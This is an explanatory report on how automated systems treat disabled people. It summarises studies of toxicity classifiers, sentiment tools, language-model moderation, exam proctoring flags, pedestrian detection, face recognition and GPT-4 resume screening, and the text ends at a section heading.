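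The cause is less certain for deafness and blindness, because that collection had fewer than 100 comments in each of the other disability categories. The association may come from the language model a classifier is built on. Hutchinson and colleagues had BERT, a widely used Google model from 2018, fill in the blank in sentences such as "A deaf person is ___". For most phrases about disability, BERT suggested negative words more often than for people in general.

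These scores may be out of date, because Google has since retrained Perspective without announcing the changes. The study also doesn't show how many real comments any website hid. It says a site could delete a comment automatically, a moderator could get to it later than to other people's, or a pop-up could ask the writer to reconsider her tone. The pop-up is probably the mildest of these, but a woman who has just written that she is deaf could reasonably be offended by it.

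### The BITS sentences

The Bias Identification Test in Sentiment (BITS) is a paired test that anyone can run on a text classifier. *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis and Toxicity Detection Models* (Narayanan Venkit and Wilson, 2021) introduced the test, and *Automated Ableism* (Narayanan Venkit, Srinath and Wilson, 2023) enlarged it to 1,920 sentences. BITS has ten templates with a gap for a word or phrase. Five are neutral, such as "My ___ neighbour has a butterfly garden", and five include an emotion, such as "The dinner with my ___ sibling was depressing".

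Four kinds of term go into the gap:

- clinical terms, such as "autism spectrum disorder" and "hearing loss"
- everyday terms, such as "autistic", "deaf" and "mentally handicapped"
- terms for people without a disability, such as "neurotypical"
- ordinary adjectives, such as "new" and "great"

The researchers corrected the grammar by hand and added 420 control sentences with no such term. The key measure is the average difference in score between a group's sentences and the controls.

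They ran the sentences through two toxicity classifiers from Detoxify, a public software library. One was trained on Wikipedia comments, and the other on data from a Jigsaw competition on reducing unintended bias. Everyday disability terms raised the toxicity score by 0.06 in the first and 0.10 in the second, while clinical terms raised it by about 0.01 in both. In the 2021 version, "autistic" and "mentally handicapped" had the highest toxicity scores. A high score for "mentally handicapped" is arguably fair, since many people now find the phrase offensive. A high score for "autistic" is harder to defend, because many autistic people prefer to say "I am autistic", and the score penalises that wording more than the clinical one.

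The differences were larger in sentences taken from real posts. The researchers collected posts about disability from Reddit and Twitter and replaced "disability" or "disabled" with the same terms. With everyday terms, the Wikipedia-trained classifier averaged 0.48, compared with 0.10 for clinical terms and 0.07 for ordinary adjectives. The other classifier averaged 0.25, 0.07 and 0.04. The training meant to reduce bias seems to have helped with real posts, though not with the templates. The 0.48 is probably too high for ordinary writing, because replacing "disability" with "deaf" in a phrase like "disability benefits" produces odd English that few people would post.

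BITS also covered four sentiment analysis tools, which companies use to judge whether people are writing favourably about something. On a scale from −1 to 1, TextBlob gave "My neighbour is a tall person" a score of 0.00 and "My neighbour is a blind person" −0.50. VADER, which uses rules and a list of rated words, responded more to clinical terms, which lowered its score by 0.25 on average. "Depression" and "attention deficit disorder" lowered it the most. Whether a clinical phrase is the safer wording can therefore depend on the tool, and a disabled writer cannot tell which one a website uses.

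### Abuse that classifiers miss

Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, looked for the opposite error. They collected 175 ableist comments, which demean or stereotype disabled people, mainly by searching Twitter and Reddit for remarks that disabled people had called out. They classed 62 as explicit, such as slurs and threats, and 113 as implicit, such as "Wow, you're so brave for living with a disability." They added 25 comments that weren't ableist. Some of these had nothing to do with disability, and others described the writer's own disability, as in "I can't wear masks due to a cardiac issue".

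The researchers asked 130 disabled people and 60 non-disabled people to rate up to ten comments each for toxicity and for ableism, on a scale from 1 to 10. They also ran every comment through three toxicity classifiers and four language models. A classifier returns several scores, for threats, profanity and so on, and the researchers used the highest. The table shows the averages.

| Rater | Toxicity, ableist comments | Toxicity, other comments | Ableism, ableist comments | Ableism, other comments |
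|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 3.34 | 1.90 | – | – |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 3.39 | 1.34 | – | – |
| OpenAI moderation | 4.03 | 2.21 | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 2.97 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 1.92 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 2.53 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 3.06 | 7.34 | 3.21 |
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 2.55 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 2.44 | 6.19 | 2.25 |

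The classifiers' average scores are about half those of the disabled raters. Part of that difference may come from the scales. OpenAI describes its scores as the model's confidence that a text belongs to a category, whereas a person who gives a comment 4 out of 10 is judging how bad it is. A rank correlation avoids this problem by comparing only the order in which two raters put the comments. It is 1 if the orders match and 0 if they are unrelated. With the disabled raters, the rank correlation was 0.361 for Perspective, 0.561 for Azure and 0.571 for OpenAI. The classifiers therefore partly matched the disabled raters on which comments were worse, but often put comments in a very different order.

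The gap between the classifiers' scores and disabled people's ratings was largest for implicit ableism. Perspective and Azure also scored explicitly ableist comments significantly lower than disabled people did, but the gap was smaller. Perspective has a separate score for attacks on someone's identity, which ought to suit such comments, but it was lower than the general toxicity score.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the classifiers because they apparently received each comment alone. The people in the survey knew that a disabled person was reading the comment on social media, and the language models received a similar scenario. "Are you sure you're not just doing this for attention?" is an insult to someone who has just described a disability, but out of context it could be about almost anything. The classifiers may therefore have missed some of the abuse because they lacked context.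 A platform could provide that context by also sending the earlier messages, if the classifier can use them.

Language models came closer to the disabled raters. Their toxicity ratings for explicit ableism did not differ significantly from disabled people's. On implicit ableism, Gemini's ratings were clearly too low, and GPT-4's and Claude's were slightly too low. Disabled people gave "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" an average toxicity rating of 9.67, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. They gave "Wow your fashion sense is amazing even though you can't see" an average of 8.40, while Gemini's average was 2.60. The survey's definition of toxicity was close to Perspective's, so disabled people evidently see such compliments as remarks that make people leave a discussion.

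On the ableist comments alone, the language models' rank correlations with disabled people ranged from 0.362 for GPT-4 to 0.509 for Gemini. Agreeing on the order is harder when every comment is ableist, so these figures don't show that language models did worse than classifiers.

When asked about ableism instead of toxicity, some models made the opposite mistake and rated harmless comments as ableist. One comment said, in capitals, that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur and that it still affects them. Disabled people gave the comment 1.33 for ableism, since it criticises the slur, but Claude gave it 6.6 and Llama 6.0. A filter based on those ratings might remove a disabled person's complaint about abuse. However, the study included only 25 harmless comments, too few to show how often this would happen.

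Classifiers do even worse on polite text. In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) had six language models write conversations between hiring managers about job candidates, some of them disabled. The researchers counted lines such as "with the right tools, they can be just as productive as anyone else" as ableist because they treat disability as a defect that technology has to fix. Perspective, Azure, OpenAI's moderation model and Detoxify all gave the conversations scores near zero. This isn't surprising, because developers built these tools to find rudeness. Some readers would also dispute that the quoted line is harmful. But a company that checks its hiring software with a toxicity classifier will miss this kind of prejudice.

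### Why moving the threshold can't fix both errors

Raising a filter's threshold reduces the number of harmless comments it flags but tends to let more harmful ones through, and lowering it does the reverse. In 2020, "I am a deaf person" scored 0.44. Suppose a patronising remark to a deaf person scores 0.30. Any threshold low enough to catch the remark also flags the introduction, and a threshold above 0.44 lets both through. The worst result comes from a threshold between the two scores, which flags the introduction and lets the remark through.

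No threshold can separate the two comments correctly, because their scores are in the wrong order. Perspective's scores in the 2025 study show how much ableist and harmless comments can overlap. Ableist comments averaged 3.34 with a standard deviation of 1.97, so one that fell a standard deviation below the average would score about 1.4, which is lower than the harmless comments' average of 1.90. GPT-4 separated the two groups better. An ableist comment one standard deviation below its group's average would score about 4.6, while a harmless comment one standard deviation above its group's average would score about 4.0. A threshold between those scores would work fairly well, although it would still miss the remark about autism being a gift.

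To improve how a classifier ranks texts, a developer has to change the model or give it more information. One method is to add harmless sentences that contain words for identity groups to the training data. OpenAI says in its notes on the moderation model it released in September 2024 that curated examples reduced bias "to some degree". Adding 69,000 synthetic examples to an earlier version raised its score for finding hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, on a measure where 1 means that all hateful texts rank above all others. This improvement is for hateful content in general, so it doesn't show how much disabled people benefited.

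Another option is to set two thresholds and have a person read any comment that scores between them. This works if there are enough moderators and they know something about disability. However, people who mention a disability may wait longer for their comments to appear.

### What platforms can use at the end of 2026

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stay active until December 31, 2026, now only weeks away, and Jigsaw won't directly help customers move to another tool. Phutane and colleagues put Perspective's traffic at more than 500 million requests a day, so many websites will have needed a replacement. Some of its influence will continue after the shutdown, because AI developers have used its scores to filter training text for language models.

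The other two commercial classifiers appear to be staying. OpenAI still offers its moderation model for free and hasn't announced plans to retire it. OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the model, so the 2025 results may already be out of date. In June, InfoQ (2026) described Azure AI Content Safety as part of a Microsoft gateway for AI traffic. Azure AI Content Safety replaces Azure Content Moderator, which will close by February 2027, according to Microsoft's *Content Moderator documentation*. Both companies' guides mention disability status in their definitions of hate, so a low score for an ableist insult is a failure by the companies' own standards.

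Many platforms are now turning to language models that receive the moderation policy as written instructions. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general language models and four systems made for moderation, including OpenAI's, on 300 posts containing one of three slurs that the targeted groups have partly reclaimed. No system reliably agreed with the judgement of people from those groups. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. None of the three slurs concerns disability. The same problem could well arise with "crip", which some disabled people have reclaimed in a similar way, but that would need its own test.

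Definitions seem to work better when the text itself contains the evidence. An infantilising remark about a job candidate is usually recognisable from the words, but a slur is harder to judge because its meaning depends on who is speaking, which the post may not reveal. In the study of hiring conversations, GPT-5-chat-latest used definitions of eight forms of ableism to mark which ones occurred. Its agreement with the researchers' labels ranged from 0.75 to 0.97 depending on the form, where 1 is perfect, and from 0.78 to 0.88 on 60 further conversations. However, the conversations were all machine-written, and real comments are shorter and messier.

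Moderators may also want a model to explain its decisions. In the 2025 study of social media comments, 40 disabled people judged the four language models' explanations, and many found them vague, clinical or condescending. By contrast, *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) found that disabled participants preferred GPT-4o's notes on ableist wording in short stories to notes by other disabled people, though they agreed equally with both. More than 100 participants took part in that comparison.

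The two results conflict less than they seem to. Smith and colleagues told the human annotators to write like a spell checker and leave out personal examples. Participants in the earlier study had asked for those personal details, so the instructions may have removed what people do best. GPT-4o also wrote the stories, which were chosen to contain ableism, and may have recognised its own phrasing easily. OpenAI will shut down the GPT-4o versions in its API on January 14, 2027, and newer models have replaced all four language models from the 2025 comparison, so anyone choosing a moderation model now should rerun these tests on it. Phutane and colleagues have published their 200 comments, and BITS is also public.

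### AI-text detectors and essay scorers

The classifiers discussed so far respond to what a text mentions. A different risk arises when disability affects how a person writes, such as their spelling, sentence structure or how directly they express emotion. Narayanan Venkit and Wilson repeat an earlier warning that autistic people may express emotions differently in writing, and that automated essay grading could be inaccurate or unfair for people with cognitive or intellectual disabilities. They give no measurements of either problem. The BITS results don't measure them either, because its sentences are all in standard English and differ only in the term inserted.

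A disability could make AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a person or a language model wrote something, either more or less likely to mistake someone's writing for a machine's. Many detectors rely partly on how predictable each word is, and treat very predictable text as machine-written. They might therefore be more likely to flag the work of an autistic student who writes formally and repeats set phrases, or of a deaf student whose first language is a sign language and who keeps to common English words. A dyslexic student's misspellings would make her text less predictable and so lower the risk, but correcting them with an AI writing tool could raise it again. These guesses about mechanisms don't establish that any detector is biased against any of these students.

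Individual accounts can't show whether an AI-text detector flags autistic students more often than other people. If an autistic student reports that a detector wrongly flagged his work, that shows one false flag, but the detector also flags other people's work. His account also doesn't show which feature of his writing was responsible.

A proper study would collect essays from autistic, dyslexic, deaf and other students doing the same task, under supervision so that it's clear who wrote them. It would compare the share of each group's essays that the detector flags. To have a good chance of telling a false-flag rate of 6% from one of 2%, it would need roughly 375 students in each group, each writing one essay. A large university or an exam board could easily recruit that many. The students should use their usual spelling and dictation software, because essays typed without it may be quite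 different from the ones they normally hand in.

Researchers could use the same essays to test an automated scorer, which learns from marks teachers gave to earlier essays. Experienced teachers would mark the test essays without knowing who wrote them, and the researchers would check whether the software's marks fall further below the teachers' for some groups than for others. But matching marks wouldn't prove the scorer is fair, since teachers may also mark a dyslexic student down for spelling in an exam meant to test history.

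## What happens when exam software and cameras judge a disabled person's movements?

Exam software can flag a disabled student for possible cheating because they look away from the screen, move repeatedly or use a magnifier. Students have reported this, and the way the software works makes it likely. But nobody seems to have published a comparison of how often it flags disabled and non-disabled students, so there is much less evidence than for speech. The closest measurement compares students by skin tone. Camera systems also analyze people's movements on roads and at identity checks, where figures for disabled people are scarce too.

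### From webcam to suspicion score

Proctoring means watching candidates during an exam to deter or catch cheating. Universities quickly adopted online proctoring during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues, 2025) describes three arrangements: a person watches live, a person watches a recording, or software flags suspicious events for a person to check.

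An automated session usually starts with an identity check. The student holds a photo ID up to the webcam, and the software converts the face on the card and the student's face into two lists of numbers. If the lists differ by more than a set amount, the check fails. Some products repeat the check during the exam in case another person has taken the student's place. *Ableism And Disability Discrimination In New Surveillance Technologies* (Brown, Shetty and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that these checks may work badly for people who have conditions that affect the bones of the face or who have had facial surgery. The student may also have to carry the laptop around to scan the room. According to Ohio State's *Accessibility in Honorlock*, a guide to one of these products, students with motor disabilities may find this difficult, and blind students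 get no sound to confirm that the scan has worked.

The software then restricts what the computer can do. Honorlock blurs the screen and raises a flag if a student presses certain key combinations, some of which may be shortcuts for assistive technology. It also works poorly with magnification above 200%.

The software looks for a face in each video frame and uses the eyes and the angle of the head to estimate where the student is looking. It typically raises a flag if it finds no face or if the student seems to look off-screen for too long. Hybrid Pedagogy's *Our Bodies Encoded* names blindness, autism and nystagmus, an involuntary movement of the eyes, as conditions that may cause such flags. A student with nystagmus could trigger one while reading the question, and a blind student has no reason to look at the screen. Tics can turn the head away, as can stimming, the repeated movements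 or sounds that many autistic people make, often to stay calm. Someone with low vision may lean in so close that half their face is out of the frame, and anyone who gets up for medication or the toilet will be out of view.

Sound detection searches the microphone signal for voices. It may pick up a screen reader, a student dictating answers, or a vocal tic. Mita's article in the *Hastings Law Journal* cites a 2020 news story about a student who said software flagged her for reading a question aloud. Some people with dyslexia or ADHD read aloud to keep their place.

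Typing can also raise an alert. *When Machines Mislead* (Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee, 2025) describes a model for the Duolingo English Test that measures how long test takers hold each key and how long they wait before pressing the next. It uses this rhythm to tell people composing an answer from people copying one. The researchers estimate that it flags about 1% of honest test takers, but they give no separate figure for people who type with one hand or a mouth stick.

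Finally, the software combines the flags into a score. Respondus Monitor, which at least 1,500 American universities use, rates each recording as low, medium or high priority for review and moves the high ones to the top of the instructor's list. Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues (2022) note in *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* that the formula is secret. If the score rises with the number of flags, a student whose tic is flagged twenty times could be rated high priority, even though the twentieth flag gives the instructor almost no information beyond the first.

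### What disabled students have reported

The best direct evidence is the study by Kwapisz and colleagues, who interviewed 16 students at American colleges. All had official exam accommodations, such as extra time, and had taken a monitored exam in the previous two years. Students didn't need to have a complaint to take part, so the study is more informative than a collection of news stories, although people with bad experiences may have been more likely to volunteer.

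One student said that the software had flagged him for stimming and for moving out of the frame. Another, who has low vision, had an exam end halfway through because she reached the maximum number of flags. She had been clicking on her screen magnifier and leaning forward to see. When she explained this to the live proctor, the proctor said that flagging her was the procedure. She retook the exam with a different proctor, who flagged her less often. She also said that she usually got more flags than the classmates she had asked, which is the closest the study comes to a comparison.

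The monitoring affected students even when it raised no flag. Seven said it hurt their concentration. A student with ADHD described trying to keep still, failing, becoming more anxious and then moving more, so fear of being flagged can cause the movement that triggers a flag. Another student needed to change a wet diaper, couldn't find a way to contact the proctor, and finished the exam without changing it. But the same student had once taken a quiz from a hospital bed and valued being able to do so. Abolishing remote exams would therefore take a useful option away from some disabled students.

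Brown and colleagues state that disabled students are more likely to be flagged. They cite earlier articles and a survey of law students' concerns about the 2020 bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers, but give no flag rates. Their most detailed case involves a human error. Courtney Bergan had permission to take breaks during the law school admission test, but the remote proctor refused to let her leave the camera's view. By the last section, she needed the toilet so badly that she was clicking through answers. Bergan also has uncontrolled eye movements and reasonably suspects that they will get her flagged in later exams, but the case includes no recorded flag for them.

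The press accounts vary in quality. Healthy Debate's *‘Foolproof’ exam software creating barriers for students with disabilities* quotes Courtney Huffman, a Canadian student with type 1 diabetes who reads her blood sugar on her phone. She said she often tried to get through exams without checking it because she feared being accused of cheating. The article also reports, through a friend, that a second student with diabetes was allowed only two one-minute toilet breaks. Truthout's *Surveillance Tech Is Wrongly Accusing Disabled Students of Cheating on Tests* claims that the proctoring product Proctorio often flagged students with ADHD at Miami University in Ohio, but it adds little because it names no students and gives no figures.

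Taken together, these accounts establish that false flags happen to disabled students and can end an exam, but not how often.

### The measurement that exists for skin tone

The study by Yoder-Himes and colleagues is an example of a proper comparison. They took the Respondus Monitor reports for about 357 students on four science courses at the University of Louisville in autumn 2020. They classified each student's skin tone from a photograph, obtained race and sex from university records, and compared the software's output across these groups.

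| Average per student | Darker skin (41 students) | Medium skin (187) | Lighter skin (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags of all kinds | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| "Missing from frame" flags | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of exam time flagged | 7.64% | 3.33% | 1.56% |
| Share of exam time with a face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |

The researchers then checked whether the students had behaved differently. They watched the videos still available, which covered 298 students, and found no significant difference between the groups in apparent cheating, background noise or leaving the frame. Students with darker skin were slightly more often lit from behind or from the side, which may explain a little of the gap. Twelve students seemed to be cheating, none of them Black, and the software had rated eight of the 12 as low priority.

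On average, men and women received almost the same number of flags. But women with darker skin received several times as many as women with lighter skin, a difference that the average for all women didn't show. An average for all disabled students could also fail to show a high rate of flags for students with nystagmus.

These figures describe one product in 2020, and the company may have improved it since. The study included a few students with disabilities such as impaired vision, but too few to analyse. Yoder-Himes and colleagues say that a study of disability would need far more students from several institutions. The number needed depends on how much the false-flag rates differ between groups. To have a good chance of telling a rate of 40% from one of 5%, researchers would need about 20 to 25 students in each group. To tell 10% from 5%, they would need about 435 in each, which is far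 more students with nystagmus than most universities have.

A study of disability would also need a better way to find out who cheated than reviewing the video. In Louisville, the software failed to detect faces that anyone watching the video could see. But a student with nystagmus really does look away from the screen. The software may record her gaze correctly and still mistake it for a sign of cheating, and a person watching the video could make the same mistake.

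Researchers can avoid that problem by staging an exam in which they know who is cheating. Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues did this with 30 computer science students in *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (2021). They asked six to cheat and five to act nervous but answer honestly. The software flagged none of the six. With only six cheaters, a system that catches 40% of them would still miss all six about one time in 20. But *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024), a review of AI in testing, also reports little peer-reviewed evidence that remote proctoring detects cheating. Repeating the experiment with disabled students would measure both the catch rate and the false-flag rate.

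### How much a flag is worth

A false-flag rate doesn't tell an instructor how likely a flagged student is to have cheated. That also depends on how many students cheat and how many of them the software catches:

share of flags that are correct = (c × s) / (c × s + (1 − c) × f)

Here c is the share of students who cheat, s is the share of cheaters the software flags, and f is the share of honest students it flags.

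The following numbers are invented. Suppose 1,000 students take an exam, and 50 of them have a condition that affects their gaze. Among students with and without such a condition, 2% cheat, and the software flags 80% of those who do. It also wrongly flags 5% of the honest students without such a condition and 40% of the honest students with one.

| | 950 students with typical gaze | 50 students with a condition affecting gaze |
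|---|---|---|
| Cheats | 19 | 1 |
| Cheats flagged | 15.2 | 0.8 |
| Honest students | 931 | 49 |
| Honest students flagged | 46.6 | 19.6 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 25% | 4% |

Even for typical students, three flags in four are wrong, because honest students far outnumber cheats. Among the 50 students with nystagmus, 24 flags in 25 are wrong. These students are 5% of the class but receive about 30% of the false flags. An instructor who knew only that a fifth of all flags were correct would trust a flag against a student with nystagmus about five times as much as she should.

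The share of flags that are correct depends on how many students cheat. If 10% of students cheated, 64% of flags in the larger group would be correct and 18% in the smaller one. An instructor can't remove the gap between the groups by assuming that cheating is common, because the gap comes from the false-flag rates.

Real exams can produce many flags and few confirmed violations. According to ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations*, 8,920 people completed California's remote bar exam in October 2020, and 3,190 of them, or 36%, had recordings flagged for review. The state bar sent 432 notices of possible violations. By early January it had upheld 47, about 1.5% of the flagged candidates, with six still pending. Some of those 47 may not have cheated, since the notices cited problems such as eyes out of view and audio that didn't work. The bar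 gave no breakdown by disability.

### Does human review catch the mistakes?

Vendors respond that accusations of misconduct come from human reviewers, not from their software. In Bloomberg Tax's *Cheating Scandal Aside, New Remote Bar Looks a Lot Like Old One*, the head of ExamSoft, which supplied the bar exam software, says the company makes no decisions about misconduct. A human proctor reviews each recording, and then the state bar does its own review. Duolingo says trained proctors examine every session of its English test.

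The bar exam partly supports them. California's reviewers dismissed the great majority of flags, and New York, which used the same supplier, investigated only 13 of its 5,150 remote candidates. But a lawyer who represented some of the California candidates told ABA Journal that the bar had sent notices before anyone had looked at the files. The bar said its staff had reviewed the videos first. Either way, hundreds of people had to answer accusations that the bar later dropped.

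In ordinary courses, schools often didn't review the flagged sessions. ProctorU (2021) found that schools and testing bodies had looked at only about 11% of the sessions its AI tools flagged, and it cites an audit at the University of Iowa that found 14%. ProctorU had a commercial reason to stress these figures, because it published them when announcing that it would stop selling AI-only proctoring and use human proctors for every session. Habits may also have changed in the five years since. But its explanation, that review takes too long, is believable. It estimates that checking the recordings of a one-hour exam for 150 students can take nine hours.

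Unreviewed flags may do no harm if instructors ignore them, but instructors told Yoder-Himes and colleagues that they often used the software as their main way to identify cheats. They also said they rarely reported these cases to the university, and cases that an instructor handles informally leave no record to count.

Duolingo has tested how often trained proctors reject false alerts. Belzak and colleagues chose sessions in which neither the software nor the proctors had found anything wrong, added false alerts for copied typing, and mixed these sessions in with the proctors' normal work. The proctors, who didn't know about the experiment, rejected 50% of the false alerts in early 2025. Duolingo then told proctors not to uphold an alert unless they saw suspicious behaviour in the video, and in a second round that July the proctors rejected 71%. They also rejected more of the real alerts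 (13%, up from 9%), and nobody knows how many of those alerts were correct.

So even with better instructions, trained proctors upheld almost three in ten false alerts. Their decisions also differed by the test taker's nationality. In the first round, they rejected 68% of the false alerts against Western test takers and 18% of those against Chinese test takers. In the second, they rejected 87% and 71%. The experiment did not look at disability, but both versions of the instructions list unusual body movements and irregular eye movements as behaviour that can support an alert. If the typing model wrongly flags someone with nystagmus or tics, the proctor will see those movements in the video and may take them as confirmation. Human review protects a disabled student from a false alert only when the reviewer relies on evidence that her disability doesn't affect.

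Suppose reviewers in the invented exam work at the Duolingo rates, rejecting 71% of the false flags and 13% of the correct ones. About half of the remaining flags against typical students would then be correct, compared with only about 11% of those against students with a gaze condition. This assumes that the rates are the same for both groups, which is optimistic if reviewers treat eye movement as evidence of cheating.

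Removing the AI wouldn't necessarily make the decisions fairer. In *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring*, Belzak found that proctors were more likely to report people of other nationalities than people like themselves. Belzak also found that decisions based on AI alerts might be less prone to this bias than those made by humans alone. The same could conceivably be true of disability if proctors are prejudiced against people who move unusually.

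### Accommodations arranged in advance

Universities also argue that students can arrange accommodations before the exam, and sometimes this works well. One student whom Kwapisz and colleagues interviewed told the disability office that she couldn't concentrate while someone was watching her, and she was able to take exams without video monitoring.

The software can make accommodations harder to arrange. Ohio State tells instructors that Honorlock can't exempt one student from an exam's settings. If a setting conflicts with an accommodation, the university has to find another way to supervise that student, possibly without Honorlock. The university also warns that Honorlock may flag behaviour it has already approved, and advises instructors to watch the whole recording and promise students that such flags won't count against them. This advice is sensible, but the student still has to rely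 on a busy instructor to read the accommodation letter and then watch an hour or more of video.

The person on duty also has to know about an approved accommodation and honor it. Bergan's never took effect because the proctor overruled it. Huffman had emailed her professor about her needs, then found seven invigilators on the video call. She assumed none of them knew about her needs, so she took no breaks. Advance arrangements don't help students who haven't disclosed a disability or don't yet have a diagnosis.

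Developers could change the detector itself. Fauss and Choi (2025), in *A Fairness-Promoting Detection Objective With Applications in AI-Assisted Test Security*, propose setting a maximum false-alarm rate for each group and then catching as many cheaters as that limit allows. So far they have demonstrated this on synthetic data. In the invented exam, a 5% limit for everyone would cut false flags in the smaller group from about 20 to two or three. The system would probably miss more cheaters in that group, because gaze is a weaker sign of cheating there. The developer would also need to know who belongs to the group, which requires disclosure.

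A simpler remedy is to stop treating gaze as evidence and rely on signs of cheating that a disability doesn't also produce. When Belzak and colleagues revised their instructions, they added the presence of an outside resource to the list of suspicious signs. A phone showing the answers is good evidence of cheating by anyone, but a proctor would still have to distinguish it from a phone showing a blood sugar reading.

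### Wheelchair users on the road

A driving system also has to interpret movement, but its dangerous error is missing a pedestrian or misjudging where she is going, whereas exam software harms a student by detecting something that isn't there.

The system usually detects a person in the camera or other sensor data, tracks her, and then predicts where she will be a few seconds later. A detector trained mainly on people walking upright may miss someone in a wheelchair, who is lower down and partly hidden by the chair. Treviranus describes driving models that would have run over her friend, who pushes her wheelchair backwards. That seems to be a failure of prediction rather than detection.

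Suppose a woman moves backwards at 1.5 metres per second, and a system assumes that she will go the way she is facing at the same speed. After two seconds, she is three metres behind her starting point, but the system expects her to be three metres in front of it. The six-metre error is nearly the width of two traffic lanes. A developer can make the detector more sensitive so that it misses fewer pedestrians, though this causes some unnecessary braking and wouldn't correct the error in the predicted direction.

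Her anecdote is weak evidence about the cars on the road in 2026. A useful study would compare wheelchair users with people walking, seen at the same distance and in the same light, and report how often the detector missed each group and how many metres off the predictions were. It should include wheelchair users who push with their feet, use powered chairs or travel backwards.

### Faces and gestures

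Independent testing of face recognition is well established, but it has largely left out disability. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 systems and found that most had different error rates for people of different ages, sexes and races. Brown and colleagues report that by 2022 NIST had found significant improvements in recognising women of colour. NIST's tests didn't measure bias related to disability, so they can't show whether recognition has also improved for people with facial differences. Brown and colleagues list albinism, tumours and the skin condition ichthyosis among the conditions that might cause errors, but they give no error rates.

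A 2016 study of blind people and people with low vision found that those who had never used a face recognition app struggled to take usable selfies, especially with conventional face detection. This problem arises before the software compares any faces, and a developer might fix much of it with spoken directions such as "move the phone left".

Some video job interviews have used software that tries to infer attention or emotion from a person's face. Parkinson's disease can reduce facial expression, and facial paralysis can prevent a smile, so the software may label an attentive person as bored, and spoken directions wouldn't prevent that error.

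Guo and colleagues predicted in 2019 that tremor would cause errors in gesture recognition. Because medication can change a tremor within hours, a researcher could record the same person making the same gestures before and after a dose and count the errors each time. That would come close to a paired test, although practice and tiredness could also affect the second recording.

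## Do hiring systems mark down disabled applicants?

A hiring system can mark down a disabled applicant because her CV mentions a disability, she discloses one on a form, or a test measures her speech, speed or manner. In experiments published in 2024 and 2025, mentioning or disclosing a disability usually made a language model less likely to pick a candidate. The evidence on tests and recorded interviews is mainly legal complaints that no court has decided, though one large study of real applicants is fairly reassuring.

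### CVs that mention a disability

In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare two versions of a CV for a real student research job at a large American software company. The CV belonged to one of the researchers, a disabled graduate student in computer science. The second version added four items that each named a disability: a finalist place for a leadership award, a $2,000 scholarship, a seat on a student panel and membership of a student association. Together, these items made up less than 7% of the CV.

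The researchers made six such versions, five for specific conditions and one for "disability" in general. They asked GPT-4 ten times to rank each version against the original, using prompts adapted from recruiters' websites. They then repeated the test with a customised GPT-4 instructed to avoid prejudice against disabled people. The table shows how often each model put the disability version first.

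| Disability on the CV | GPT-4 | Customised GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Autism | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Deafness | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Depression | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Blindness | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| "Disability" | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Total | 15 of 60 | 37 of 60 |

The disability version listed more achievements, so Glazko and colleagues argue that a fair ranking would always put it first. Even if the panel and student club count for nothing, it should come first about half the time, or 30 times in 60. The result for autism is hard to explain by luck, since ten coin tosses would all come up tails only about once in a thousand attempts. Luck is a more plausible explanation for depression and cerebral palsy, because chance alone would produce a result at least that poor about one time in 18.

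GPT-4's rankings were also inconsistent. When it compared two identical copies of the CV, it ranked one higher three times in ten instead of declaring a tie.

The second CV differs from the first both in having extra items and in mentioning a disability. A stricter paired test would compare a "leadership award" with a "disability leadership award". The researchers rejected that option because an award open to everyone may look more prestigious than one open to fewer people. They did check that GPT-4 didn't penalise extra awards unrelated to disability, so it probably wasn't just reacting to a longer CV.

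GPT-4's explanations for its choice often described the disabled candidate's research as narrow. In one trial, the explanation described her work as centred on "AI for cerebral palsy", although the only additions to the CV were the award, the scholarship, the panel and the club. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its ranking, but they can still do damage because a recruiter may believe that the candidate has a narrow focus.

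The researchers built the customised version without programming, using OpenAI's tool for personal chatbots, and told it to draw on principles of disability justice and to advocate for inclusive hiring. The improvement was large for deafness but absent for depression, and only the changes for deafness and general "disability" were statistically significant. The test also can't show whether the instructions made GPT-4 fairer or simply made it favour any CV that mentions disability, because the CV that mentioned disability was always the stronger one. Including some weaker CVs that mention disability would distinguish between the two.

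These results cover one CV, one job and a model that newer ones have replaced. Sixty trials with the same CV show how consistently GPT-4 treated that CV, but give little evidence of how it would treat a nurse's or a driver's. An employer would need to repeat the test on its current model, which may treat disabled applicants better or worse than GPT-4 did, and could do so cheaply with several hundred CVs.

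A CV can also reveal a disability without naming it. The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* allege that Workday's software, which handles applications for many employers, used signs such as employment gaps and medical leave, according to HR Dive (2026). An applicant can't hide two years without a job as easily as she can leave out an award. Testers could add such a gap to one CV in a pair and measure how it changes the system's rating.

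### Forms that ask about disability

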